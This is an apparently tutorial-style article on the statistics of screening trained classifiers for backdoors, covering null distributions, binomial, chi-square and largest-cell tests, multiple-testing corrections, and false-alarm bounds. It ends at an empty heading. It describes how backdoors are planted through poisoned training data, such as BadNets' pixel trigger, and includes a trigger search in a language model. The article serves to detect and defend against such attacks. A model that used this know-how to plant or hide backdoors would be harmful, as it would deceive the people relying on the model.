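# Testing Whether a Model Picks One Class Too Often: Null Distributions and False Alarms in Backdoor Screening

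## Background: classes, backdoors and the parts of a statistical test

Backdoor screening checks a trained machine-learning model for hidden behaviour that somebody planted in it. In one family of screening methods, the tester feeds the model random noise, or disturbs it in some other way, and counts how often it gives each possible answer. An answer that comes up far too often may be the one an attacker built in. Deciding how often is too often is hard, because untampered models also give some answers more often than others. The tester needs to know how large this imbalance normally is to tell a suspicious count from an ordinary one.

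### Classifiers and backdoors

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label a photograph of a road sign "stop", "speed limit" or "warning". With K classes, the model computes K scores for each input and outputs the class with the highest score. Every input therefore gets a label, even an image of pure static, and all the counting methods depend on this.

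A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a model output an attacker's chosen class (the target class) when the input contains a particular pattern (the trigger). *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) gives the example of a face-recognition model that labels any face "Bill Gates" if the picture contains a specific symbol. A clean model is one in which nobody has planted a backdoor.

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data. In *BadNets*, the paper that introduced the attack, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started with a standard classifier of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, added one bright pixel to the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies the attacker's chosen label. Then they retrained the model on the mixture. They tested all 90 ways of relabeling one digit as another. The model failed to give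 the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of images with the bright pixel. On ordinary images, its error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above the clean model's, and in some cases slightly lower.

That last result explains why ordinary accuracy tests miss a backdoor. A buyer checks a model on held-out images that do not contain the trigger, and the attacker expects this check and builds the model to pass it. Gu and colleagues got much the same result with road signs. Their clean model averaged 90.0% accuracy and a version with a backdoor triggered by a yellow square averaged 89.3%, but the backdoored version classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square on them as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the model classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

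Cruder forms of sabotage are easier to catch than backdoors. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), contrasts backdoors with "availability" attacks, which corrupt the training data to degrade a model's overall performance. Routine tests usually reveal these attacks.

A clean model can also look backdoored. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that spent several years on detecting backdoors, which it calls "trojans". The paper points out that when a network consistently gets one category wrong, the cause may be a trojan or just bad training, and it can be difficult to tell which. False positives were a major issue throughout the programme, even though the organisers tried to make their test models as accurate as possible, partly to keep detectors from reacting to ordinary mistakes.

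### Why a backdoor might show without its trigger

A tester who knew the trigger could apply it and check the model's output. Normally only the attacker knows it, and there are too many possible patterns to try. Screening by counting therefore works only if planting a backdoor also changes how the model classifies inputs that don't contain the trigger.

A classifier assigns every input to a class, so it divides the space of possible inputs into K regions. Poisoned training enlarges the target's region, since any picture with the trigger now belongs there whatever else it shows. The enlargement seems to go well beyond the exact trigger. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) presents evidence that poisoning creates many effective triggers besides the one the attacker planted. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the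 Backdoor*, compare a backdoored network to a many-to-one mapping, in which patterns that look quite different all push the network's internal representation into the region it labels with the target class. In their experiments, when defences had cut the original trigger's success rate to that of random guessing, other patterns still worked more than 90% of the time. If so many patterns lead to the target class, then noise ought to be assigned to that class more often than to others. Ren and Li (2024), in *ProP*, make this the key assumption of their detection method.

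This argument has a gap, because Abad and colleagues found their alternative patterns by optimisation, adjusting each image step by step towards the target class. Random noise might almost never hit a region that a directed search reaches easily. Only measurements with actual noise can show how often it does.

In *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020) planted a backdoor by putting a three-by-three-pixel patch on 10% of the training images. They then added increasing random noise to ordinary images and tracked the class scores. The noise had little effect on the clean model, but the backdoored model's predictions drifted to the target class, which the paper describes as a "sink". They also show mathematically that when the noise is very weak, the network's response is close to linear and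 the average change in every class score is zero. The sink appears only when the noise is strong enough for the network's nonlinearity to matter, so a tester who uses too little noise will miss it.

Disturbing the inside of the network can have a similar effect. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) compares three image classifiers, one clean and two with backdoors aimed at class 0. The experiment altered each network's neurons to make it perform as badly as possible on ordinary images. Most of the backdoored networks' errors went to class 0, a much higher proportion than in the clean network. But the clean network's errors were also uneven, and favoured a class that nobody had targeted, such as class 3. One clean network is also not enough to measure how much clean networks differ from each other, which turns out to be the more important quantity.

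The argument is weaker for some backdoors than for others. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) assumes one target class per attack and notes that most related work does the same, but an attack can have several. Gu and colleagues also built an "all-to-all" backdoor, which makes the model label each digit as the next one up, so no single class has an obvious reason to stand out. TrojAI often used triggers that work only on images of one source class. The organisers also put the same trigger on images of other classes and kept the correct labels, so that the network would not learn to assign every image with the trigger to the target class. Such training probably enlarges the target's region less than training with a trigger that works on every class.

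### Class-selection frequency and the running example

A query set is the collection of inputs or internal disturbances that a tester uses to probe a model, such as a thousand noise images or a thousand perturbed photographs. The class-selection frequency of a class is the share of the query set on which that class is the model's top choice. If the model picks class k on n_k of n queries, the frequency is n_k/n. This frequency depends on both the model and the query set, so the same model might pick "frog" for 13% of noise images and 4% of perturbed photographs.

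Now take a model with ten classes and give it 1,000 random inputs. If it picked every class equally often, each would receive about 100. Consider two possible results for one class, which the tester named before looking:

- Case A: the class receives 130 of the 1,000.
- Case B: the class receives 300 of the 1,000.

Both are above 100. Whether either is a reason for suspicion depends on what clean models do.

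### The parts of a test

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is that the model is clean. The tester reduces the results to one number, the test statistic, which in the example is the count for the named class. The null distribution is the distribution of that statistic when the model is clean. It specifies how often a clean model would produce a count of 95, 130 or 300.

The tester has to either assume a null distribution or estimate one from measurements. The simplest assumption is the uniform null, under which a clean model picks each of K classes with probability 1/K. With ten classes and 1,000 independent inputs, the count for each class then has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 9.5.

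The p-value is the probability, under the null distribution, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. In case A, it is the probability that a clean model picks the named class 130 or more times, which is a little over one in a thousand under the uniform null. In case B, it is very close to zero.

Before looking at the results, the tester fixes a significance level, alpha, and flags the model if the p-value is at or below it. With alpha at 0.01 and the uniform null, both cases lead to a flag. A flag on a clean model is a false positive, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean models that the test flags. If the null distribution is right, this rate equals alpha, or is slightly lower because counts are whole numbers. If the null distribution is wrong, the rate can be much higher or lower than alpha.

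Power is the share of backdoored models that the test flags. It depends on how strongly backdoors distort the counts. A rule that flags only counts above 200 would catch a backdoored model that looks like case B but miss one that looks like case A. Lowering the threshold to 120 would catch both but produce more false positives.

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the model is clean, so it cannot also be the probability that the model is clean. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) introduces the American Statistical Association's formal statement, which warns against this common misreading. For example, if a tester screens only models without backdoors, every flagged model is clean, however small its p-value. A large p-value does not show that a model is clean either, since a backdoor that leaves the class frequencies unchanged would also produce one.

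The same statement also warns that a small p-value counts against either the null hypothesis or the assumptions behind the calculation, which matters even more for backdoor screening. In case A, the calculation assumed that clean models pick all ten classes equally often. If clean models of this type typically assign 5% to 20% of random inputs to the named class, then 130 out of 1,000 is unremarkable and only case B stands out. The small p-value in case A would then be evidence against the uniform null, which is false for clean models too.

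The tester cannot learn whether 13% is unusual for a clean model by running more queries on the same model. Say the tester runs 100,000 inputs instead of 1,000, and the model assigns 13,000 of them to the class. The tester now knows to within a fraction of a percentage point that this model picks the class 13% of the time, and the p-value under the uniform null has become extremely small. But as Wasserstein and Lazar note, any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough. The only way to find out whether 13% is unusual is to look at more clean models.

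### Counts, other scores and where the null comes from

Counting top choices is the most direct way to look for a favoured class, but other scores can also be used. The best known comes from *Neural Cleanse*. As Ren and Li describe it, the method searches, for each class, for the smallest change to the input that makes the model assign images of other classes to that one. A planted trigger already provides such a change, so the target class should need an unusually small one. Low scores are therefore suspicious, whereas with counts high values are.

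If the tester knows how often a clean model picks a class, the number of times it picks that class over independent queries follows a binomial distribution. No comparable formula gives the size of the smallest change that a clean model should need, so the null distribution for that score has to come from data.

For either kind of score, there are three places to get a null distribution:

- **Random assignment by the tester:** the tester draws the target class of each experimental model by lot, so that a class chosen without any knowledge of the draw matches it with probability exactly 1/K.
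- **The model's other classes:** the tester treats the remaining K − 1 classes of the same model as examples of how a class without a backdoor scores, and asks whether the suspect class is out of line with them.
- **Reference models:** the tester runs the same query set through models known to be clean and sees how the statistic varies from one to the next.

Reference models are the most direct way to learn how much clean models differ, but training them can take a lot of compute. NIST notes that one detection method, which trains a second classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones, requires its user to train thousands of models first.

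## Counting tests when the expected rate is known

Suppose the tester knows exactly how often a clean model picks each class. This is rarely true for real networks, but assuming it lets the tester calculate every p-value, and the same tests still work once the tester has learned the null distribution from data. The examples below use a uniform null with ten classes and 1,000 queries, so each class has an expected count of 100.

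### One class named in advance

For a class that the tester named before looking, the count X follows a binomial distribution. If a clean model picks the class with probability p₀ each time, the chance of x or more hits in n queries is

P(X ≥ x) = Σ C(n, j) · p₀^j · (1 − p₀)^(n−j), summed over j from x to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j queries hit. This sum is the p-value.

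In case A, the class received 130 of the 1,000 queries. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 9.49, so 130 is 3.16 standard deviations above the mean. The exact sum gives a p-value of 0.00134, meaning about one clean model in 750 would have a count at least this high. A normal approximation gives 0.0008, which is too small because the binomial distribution has a longer upper tail here. A computer can calculate the exact sum instantly, so there is no reason to approximate. In case B, with 300 hits, the p-value is below 10⁻⁶⁷.

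At a significance level of 0.01, the lowest count that the test flags is 124. A count of 123 has a p-value of 0.0104, slightly above the threshold, and a count of 124 has a p-value of 0.0079, so the test's actual false-positive rate is 0.79%.

Bonetti, Cirillo and Ogay (2019), in *Computing the exact distributions of some functions of the ordered multinomial counts*, compare the uniform null with an alternative in which one named class has a raised probability and the other classes share the rest equally. The most powerful test is based on the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two hypotheses. For a fixed number of queries, this ratio depends on the data only through the named class's count. The most powerful test therefore flags high counts of that class, whatever the size of the increase in its probability.

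### How many queries the test needs

Power depends on how far a backdoor raises the rate. Say the tester wants to catch models that pick the named class 15% of the time instead of 10%. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the agency's statistics handbook, gives an approximate formula for the number of queries:

N ≥ [ (z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Here p₁ is the raised rate, z_α is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability alpha, and z_β is the same for the accepted chance of missing the rise. The page also recommends adding 1/(p₁ − p₀), which is 20 queries in this example, because counts are whole numbers. For a rise from 10% to 15% the totals are:

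| Significance level | Queries for 80% power | Queries for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 273 | 382 |
| 0.01 | 419 | 555 |
| 0.001 | 623 | 787 |

Smaller rises take more observations to detect. In NIST's example, detecting a rise from 10% to 20% at the 0.05 level with 90% power takes 112 observations. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes more than three times as many.

The thousand queries in the running example are enough. With the threshold at 124 hits, the test flags a model with a true rate of 15% about 99% of the time. A hundred queries are too few, because the threshold at the 0.05 level is then 16 hits and the test flags the same model only about 43% of the time. All these figures are based on a rate of 10% for every clean model.

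### All the classes together

A tester who has no particular class in mind can ask whether the whole set of counts fits the null. Pearson's chi-square statistic compares each observed count O with its expected count E and adds up the results:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E, summed over the K classes.

When the null is true and the counts are large, X² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. There are K − 1 rather than K because the counts must add up to n, so the last count follows from the others. With ten classes, X² for a clean model exceeds 16.92 about 5% of the time and 21.67 about 1% of the time.

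The approximation fails when expected counts are small. The OpenStax textbook chapter *11.2 Goodness-of-Fit Test* requires an expected count of at least five in every class. Under the uniform null, that means at least 50 queries for ten classes and at least 5,000 for an image classifier with 1,000 classes.

An exact multinomial test avoids the approximation by adding up the probabilities of all possible sets of counts whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one. But for n queries and K classes there are C(n + K − 1, K − 1) possible sets (Resin, 2020, *A Simple Algorithm for Exact Multinomial Tests*), or about 2.9 × 10²¹ for 1,000 queries and ten classes. Resin's algorithm avoids most of the computation by searching only near the expected counts, though its running time still grows exponentially with the number of classes.

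Simulation is usually the practical choice. The computer draws n labels at random with the null probabilities, calculates the statistic, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of simulated values at least as large as the observed one. Testers commonly add one to both the numerator and denominator of this share so that the p-value is never zero. With 10,000 runs, a p-value near 0.01 has a standard error of about 0.001. The method works for unequal null probabilities, small counts and any statistic the tester chooses.

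Simulation gives the right p-value for a statistic, but the statistic may still be poor at detecting a false model. *Chi-square and classical exact tests often wildly misreport significance* (2011) includes examples, with as few as 20 draws, in which the classical statistics gave almost no evidence against a plainly false model. A simpler statistic, the root-mean-square difference between observed and expected proportions, rejected it with near certainty. Chi-square divides by the expected count, which gives rare classes a lot of weight. When the null probabilities are very unequal, chance variation among many rare classes can therefore hide a large excess in a common one.

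With equal null probabilities, chi-square remains useful even when there are fewer queries than classes, provided that its null distribution is simulated. Computer scientists call this problem "uniformity testing", and one of their methods counts collisions, which are pairs of queries that received the same label. Two queries collide with probability 1/K under the uniform null and more often under any other distribution. For a fixed number of queries, the collision count and X² rank results in the same order. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) proves that the number of queries this method needs grows only as √K/ε², where ε is the distance from uniformity that the tester wants to detect, and that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. A hundred times as many classes therefore require only about ten times as many queries.

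### One outlying class that nobody named

In backdoor screening, the tester usually expects the model to favour one class but does not know which. The natural statistic is then the largest of the K counts. Bonetti and colleagues derive this "largest-cell" test from the binomial test. They run the best test for each class and reject the null if any of these tests is significant. Since the classes have equal null probabilities, the tests share one threshold, and the procedure reduces to checking whether the largest count reaches it.

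The threshold has to come from the null distribution of the largest count. Using the distribution for a class chosen in advance would ignore that the tester picked this class because it had the largest count. Bonetti and colleagues call this mistake the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

*Computing the distribution of the maximum in balls-and-boxes problems* (Ewens and Wilf, 2007) examines eight cases of childhood leukaemia in Niles, Illinois, over five years in which 1.6 were expected. For a town chosen before seeing the case counts, the probability of eight or more cases is about 0.00026. But the United States then had the equivalent of 9,000 communities of that size, and the probability that at least one of them would reach eight cases by chance was 90%.

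For equal null probabilities there is an exact formula. The probability that no class receives more than m of the n queries is n!/Kⁿ times the coefficient of xⁿ in

(1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^m/m!)^K.

Ewens and Wilf give a short recurrence for this coefficient. Simulation gives a similar answer. In the Niles example, 1,000 simulated runs estimated the probability of a maximum of eight or fewer as 0.678, and the exact value is 0.665. To simulate the null distribution of the largest count, the tester follows the same steps as for chi-square but records the largest count in each run.

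With ten classes and 1,000 queries, the largest count must be at least 126 for a flag at the 0.05 level and 131 at the 0.01 level. Case A's count of 130 now has a p-value of about 0.013, ten times what it would be for a class named in advance, so it is flagged at 0.05 but not at 0.01.

When a classifier has many classes and queries are few, some class will look heavily favoured by chance. DasGupta's *Exact Tail Probabilities and Percentiles of the Multinomial Maximum* tabulates exact values for 100 queries spread over 100 equally likely classes. The expected count is one per class, yet some class receives four or more queries 87% of the time.

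If the null probabilities are unequal, the class with the highest raw count will mostly be the one that is most common under the null. The tester should first convert each count to the number of standard deviations above its expected value, or to a binomial p-value, and then take the most extreme result. The null distribution again comes from simulation.

### What each test detects

Suppose case A's other nine classes show ordinary random variation, and compare it with a new case C, in which five classes are moderately high and five moderately low.

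| | Counts | Chi-square test | Largest-cell test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 130, 112, 105, 103, 100, 97, 94, 90, 87, 82 | X² = 17.2, p-value 0.046 | largest 130, p-value 0.013 |
| Case C | five classes at 115, five at 85 | X² = 22.5, p-value 0.007 | largest 115, p-value 0.54 |

At alpha = 0.02, the tests disagree about both models. Chi-square sums the deviations of all ten classes, so ordinary variation in the other nine dilutes the one large excess in case A, while ten modest deviations in case C add up to a strong result. The largest-cell test uses only the top count, and under the null the largest count is 115 or more in over half of all runs.

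Theory supports using the two kinds of test this way when there are many classes. Bhattacharya and Mukherjee (2021), in *Sparse Uniformity Testing*, find that a chi-square-type test is best when more than about √K of the K classes deviate from uniformity, and that a combination including maximum-type tests is best when fewer do. They assume that every other class has probability exactly 1/K, which doesn't quite fit a target class that takes a little from every other class. *Locally sharp goodness-of-fit testing in sup norm for high-dimensional counts* (Kotekal, Chhor and Gao, 2024) is a closer match because it studies how far a single class must deviate before any test can reliably detect it. A test based on the largest deviation achieves this detection limit up to a constant factor, even when the null probabilities are unequal.

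The largest-cell test is therefore the better choice for a backdoor with one target class. Chi-square also flags a model for neglecting a class or for having many mild preferences, which is a drawback in screening because neither suggests an attacker's target. The case for chi-square is stronger when a backdoor might have several targets.

### Bounds on a measured rate

The binomial distribution also shows how far to trust a measured false-positive rate. If a screening test raises no false alarms on 25 clean models, the measured rate is 0%, but the true rate could be well above that.

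The Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of true rates compatible with such a count. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters*, derives it by using the binomial test to compare every possible true rate with the observed count and keeping the rates that the test does not reject. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which a count at or below the observed one has a probability of exactly 5%.

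If a test's true false-positive rate is r, the probability of no false alarms in n clean models is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the rate, r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 11.3% for 25 models. So a test that raises no false alarms on 25 clean models might still flag one clean model in nine. A single false alarm among the 25 would raise the bound to 17.6%. For zero events in a large number of trials, Scholz also gives the "rule of three", which puts the bound at about 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 clean models with no false alarms.

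A two-sided 95% interval allows for 2.5% error at each end, so its upper limit for 0 out of 25 is higher, at 13.7%. Over repeated samples, Clopper–Pearson bounds cover the true rate at least 95% of the time, and often more. Shorter intervals exist, but their coverage can fall below the stated level. Scholz prefers the conservative Clopper–Pearson bounds for rare, undesirable events, which false alarms seem to be.

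The same method applies to the count from one model. Case A's 130 out of 1,000 gives a two-sided interval of about 11% to 15% for that model's true rate. More queries would narrow this interval but would not tighten the bound on the false-positive rate, because each trial for that bound is a whole model.

### Independent queries

These calculations assume that the tester chose the number of queries in advance, rather than stopping when the counts looked suspicious, and that the null probabilities are right for this kind of query. Most importantly, they assume that the queries are independent, which the tester can ensure by drawing a new random input from the same source for each query. The labels that a fixed model gives to a thousand separately generated noise images are independent, even if the images look alike to a person.

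Running the same image more than once breaks the assumption that the results are independent. Suppose the tester generates only 100 noise images and runs each one ten times. A deterministic classifier gives an image the same label every time, so only 100 of the 1,000 results are independent. The expected count for a named class is still 100, but its standard deviation is 30 instead of 9.49. A count of 130 now means that the classifier assigned 13 of the 100 images to the class, which has a p-value of 0.20 instead of 0.0013. A tester who kept the threshold of 124 would flag about 20% of clean models while believing the false alarm rate to be under 1%.

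Near-identical queries, such as ten slightly perturbed versions of each photograph, have the same effect to a lesser degree. If each group has m queries, and ρ is the correlation between two queries in a group (each scored 1 if the model picks the class and 0 otherwise), the variance of the count grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so 1,000 queries give about as much information as 180 independent ones.

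This problem is less obvious when the tester disturbs the inside of the network. If the tester adds random noise to the weights once and then runs 1,000 images through the altered network, that one disturbance affects all 1,000 labels and might push most of them towards the same class. To learn how the model responds to disturbances in general, the tester needs many separate disturbances and should treat each one, with all its images, as a single observation.

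Clean models can also be near-copies of each other. If 25 models all started from the same pretrained network, they may share its preferences among classes, so if one passes the test, the others tend to pass as well. The 11.3% bound assumes that the 25 models are independent, so the true false-positive rate could be higher for such a set.

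## Testing many classes of one model at once

A tester commits the Texas sharpshooter fallacy by taking the highest of a model's ten class counts and comparing it with the threshold for a class named in advance. At the 0.01 level that threshold is 124 hits, and the tester expects a false-positive rate of 0.79%. But any of the ten classes can reach the threshold by chance, so under the uniform null a clean model's highest count is 124 or more nearly 8% of the time, almost ten times the expected rate.

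The largest-cell test avoids this mistake for counts, but many detectors use other scores, and testers often run several tests on the same model. These cases require more general corrections.

### How false alarms add up

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm among all the tests on one clean model. Say the tester runs m independent tests, each with a false-positive rate of alpha. A single test gives no false alarm with probability 1 − α, and all m give none with probability (1 − α)^m. The family-wise error rate is therefore

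1 − (1 − α)^m.

With alpha at 0.05 and one test per class, it rises quickly:

| Classes tested | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 40.1% |
| 43 | 2.15 | 89.0% |
| 100 | 5 | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 50 | over 99.99% |

A widely used dataset of German traffic signs has 43 classes, so an uncorrected test would flag about nine in ten clean models trained on it. Patra and Jha (2026) checked the formula in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* by simulating 20,000 studies of a reading app that had no effect on any of 20 outcomes. At least one outcome was significant in 64.4% of the studies, compared with 64.2% from the formula.

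### Bonferroni, Šidák and Holm

With the Bonferroni correction, the tester tests each class at α/m instead of α. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the family-wise error rate is at most m × α/m = α. Equivalently, the tester can multiply the smallest p-value by m and compare the result with α. For case A's count of 130, this raises the p-value from 0.00134 to 0.0134, nearly the same as in the largest-cell test. Case B's p-value stays below 10⁻⁶⁶.

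The Šidák correction sets the per-test level so that the family-wise error rate is exactly α when the tests are independent. For m tests, that level is 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m), which is 0.00512 for ten tests at α = 0.05, compared with 0.005 under Bonferroni. The corrected p-value is 1 − (1 − p)^m, which is 0.0133 for case A. The gain over Bonferroni is tiny, and unlike Bonferroni's guarantee, Šidák's depends on how the tests relate to each other.

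Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on Bonferroni by relaxing the threshold after each success:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m. If it is larger, stop and flag nothing.
3. Otherwise flag that class and compare the next p-value with α/(m − 1), the one after with α/(m − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold.

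In case A, with alpha at 0.05, the smallest p-value, 0.00134, is below 0.05/10 = 0.005, so Holm's method flags that class. The next class has 112 hits and a p-value of about 0.11, far above 0.05/9 = 0.0056, so the method stops there.

Holm's method needs no more assumptions about dependence than Bonferroni does, and *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results* (Aickin and Gensler, 1996) calls it "uniformly better". But the two methods always agree on whether to flag a model, because Holm's first comparison is the Bonferroni test. The choice matters only if a tester wants a list of every suspicious class, perhaps because a backdoor may have several targets. If three classes had 130, 128 and 125 hits, Bonferroni would flag the first two. Holm would also flag the third, because its p-value of about 0.006 is above Bonferroni's threshold of 0.005 but below Holm's third threshold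 of 0.00625.

Bonferroni and Holm both miss more real effects than uncorrected testing does. Patra and Jha also simulated studies in which the app improved three of the 20 outcomes. Uncorrected tests found 2.43 of the three on average, but 58% of the studies had at least one false positive. Bonferroni found 1.27 and Holm found 1.29, and fewer than 5% of studies had at least one false positive under either method.

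### Class counts are not independent

The class counts from one query set depend on each other because they must add up to the number of queries. A query classified as "frog" cannot also count toward "truck". Under the uniform null with K classes, the correlation between any two counts is −1/(K − 1), or about −0.11 for ten classes.

The Bonferroni correction still holds when the tests are dependent, because the chance of at least one false alarm on a model is never higher than the sum of the chances for each class. If two false alarms sometimes occur on the same model, the sum counts that model twice and overstates the risk.

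Šidák's formula gives a p-value that is slightly too low here. Joag-Dev and Proschan (1983), in *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications*, proved that for counts of this kind, the probability that every count stays at or below some level is at most the product of the separate probabilities. The chance that at least one count exceeds the level is therefore at least as high as Šidák's formula gives. The exact p-value for case A's largest count lies between Šidák's 0.0133 and Bonferroni's 0.0134. At an alpha of 0.05, using Šidák's threshold on these counts gives a family-wise error rate of at most 5.13%, and the excess over 5% is too small to matter.

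The Simes test flags a model if, for at least one k, the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, which makes it more powerful than Bonferroni. Chi, Ramdas and Wang (2022) write in *Multiple testing under negative dependence* that experiments show the test can exceed its stated error rate when p-values are negatively dependent. They list multinomial counts as an example of such dependence, and prove that the error rate exceeds the stated rate by at most a constant factor, however many hypotheses are tested.

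Bonferroni is too strict when the tests are positively dependent. If ten tests were exact copies of each other, the tester would need no correction, and testing each at the 0.5% level would give a family-wise error rate of 0.5% rather than the intended 5%.

### A p-value for the largest score

Detectors that don't count top choices usually give each class a score and treat the highest as suspicious. Let G(r) be the probability that one score from a clean model is at most r. If a clean model's m scores are independent and all follow this distribution, the largest is at most r only when every score is, which has probability G(r)^m. The probability that a clean model's largest score is at least as high as the observed maximum r_max is then

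p = 1 − G(r_max)^m.

This is the order-statistic p-value, which is the Šidák correction in another notation. A tester who had chosen the class in advance would use the p-value p₁ = 1 − G(r_max), and substituting G(r_max) = 1 − p₁ gives 1 − (1 − p₁)^m.

*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* used this p-value in 2019. Like *Neural Cleanse*, the method looks for the smallest change that makes the model classify images of one class as another, but its score is the reciprocal of the change's size, so high scores are suspicious. According to the paper, flagging p-values below 0.05 should lead to false detections on 5% of clean classifiers. *MM-BD* (2022) applies the same kind of p-value to a score for how strongly the model can favour each class over the others.

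The 5% figure depends on an accurate G, especially in its upper tail, and estimating G from a real model introduces errors. Suppose the true probability that one score exceeds r_max is 0.001, but the fitted distribution gives 0.0005. With 90 scores, the tester calculates a p-value of 0.044 and flags the model, when the correct value is 0.086. The exponent corrects for the number of scores but not for errors in the fitted tail.

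### From classes to pairs of classes

That 2019 detector searches separately for each ordered pair of source and target classes and computes a score for each pair, because a trigger may work only on images of one source class. With K classes, there are K(K − 1) such pairs, and this number becomes the exponent in the p-value.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, reach the same exponent in two steps. They take the largest of the K − 1 scores for each target class and calculate 1 − G^(K−1), then correct the smallest of the K resulting p-values with 1 − (1 − p)^K. The two steps combine into 1 − G^(K(K−1)) if G is the same for every target, but the paper fits a separate G for each target, leaving out that target's own scores.

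More tests mean a stricter threshold for each one. As an illustration, suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution, and a backdoor shifts the average of one score upwards by 3.5 standard deviations. With Bonferroni at 0.05, the chance of detecting that score is:

| Classes | Tests, one per class | Power | Tests, one per pair | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 82% | 90 | 59% |
| 43 | 43 | 68% | 1,806 | 30% |
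| 100 | 100 | 58% | 9,900 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 35% | 999,000 | 3% |

These figures assume that the shift is the same whether the tester scores each pair separately or pools all sources. But a trigger that works on one source class may give a strong signal for its own pair and a weak one in the pooled test. A trigger that works on every class raises K − 1 of the pair scores, which gives the pairwise test more chances to detect it. Scores for pairs with the same target are probably positively correlated, which would make the correction stricter than necessary.

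*L-RED* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) compared detection methods on 60 backdoored and ten clean classifiers that sort small photographs into ten classes. Every method used eight clean images per class and a threshold of 0.05. A method that pooled all source classes with equal weight found all 20 attacks that used every source class, but only four of the 20 that used one source class. The pairwise method found 29 of the 60 attacks. L-RED, which computes one score per target class but learns how much weight to give each source class, found all 60.

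The pairwise method flagged three of the ten clean classifiers, which would happen only about 1% of the time if its false-positive rate were really 5%. This shows that the order-statistic p-value can be badly wrong. The result does not isolate the effect of running more tests, because the pairwise method also had only eight images for each search, while the others had 72. The pairwise method's null distribution was probably wrong for scores based on so few images, and correcting for the number of tests cannot fix that.

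### Tests that nobody counted

A tester who corrects for ten classes may still forget to correct for the choice of noise strength. A test can miss a backdoor if the noise is too weak, as Erichson and colleagues found, so it makes sense to try several strengths. But if the tester tries five and reports the most suspicious result, there are 50 tests instead of ten. Case A's corrected p-value becomes 50 × 0.00134 = 0.067, which is too high to flag at 0.05. If the five noise levels gave independent results, correcting only for the classes would leave a false-positive rate of up to 22.6%. Results from the same model are likely to be correlated, so the real rate would probably be lower, but still above 5%.

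Choosing the test statistic after seeing the results also produces more false positives. A tester who runs both the chi-square and the largest-cell test at the 0.05 level, and reports whichever gives the lower p-value, can have a false-positive rate of up to 10%.

Some searches involve far more candidates. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for triggers in a language model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They ranked about 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by how strongly each one pushed the model towards a label. With so many candidates, the best one will score well on any model. The best tokens for a clean model included "loves" and "awful", whose ordinary meanings push it towards a label. The gap between the two labels' best scores, which a tester might treat as a sign of a backdoor if it were large, was 0.22 in the clean model and 0.18 in the backdoored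 one.

*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* sets the thresholds of two rival methods to maximise their detections while keeping their false detections at zero. This was meant to be generous to the rivals. But because the thresholds were chosen on the same cases used to count false positives, the count of zero is weak evidence of how often the methods would flag new clean cases.

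There are three general remedies:

- **Fix the analysis in advance.** The tester writes down the query set, noise level, statistic, number of queries and alpha before running anything. Patra and Jha argue that registering such a plan matters as much as the choice of statistical method.
- **Split the data.** The tester uses some queries to choose the class and the noise level, and fresh queries to test that one choice without a correction. If case A's class came out highest in the first 500 queries and then received 65 of the other 500, the p-value would be about 0.018. That is slightly worse than the 0.013 from using all the data with a correction, but the advantage shifts towards splitting as the number of options grows.
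- **Simulate the whole procedure.** The tester simulates a clean model's results, as for the largest count, but applies every step of the analysis to them, including the search for the most suspicious setting. The null distribution then allows for all the choices.

Splitting the queries removes only the effect of chance in those queries. If a clean model is itself biased toward a class, the bias will appear in both halves.

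Simulation from a formula has the same limit, and a tester can avoid it by running the full search on real clean models. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) takes the highest score in the part of a model it scans and compares it with the highest score from the same scan of a set of clean models. This rule flagged every backdoor in the paper. It also flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, because the clean models used to set the threshold all came from one training recipe.

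### Adding queries until the result is significant

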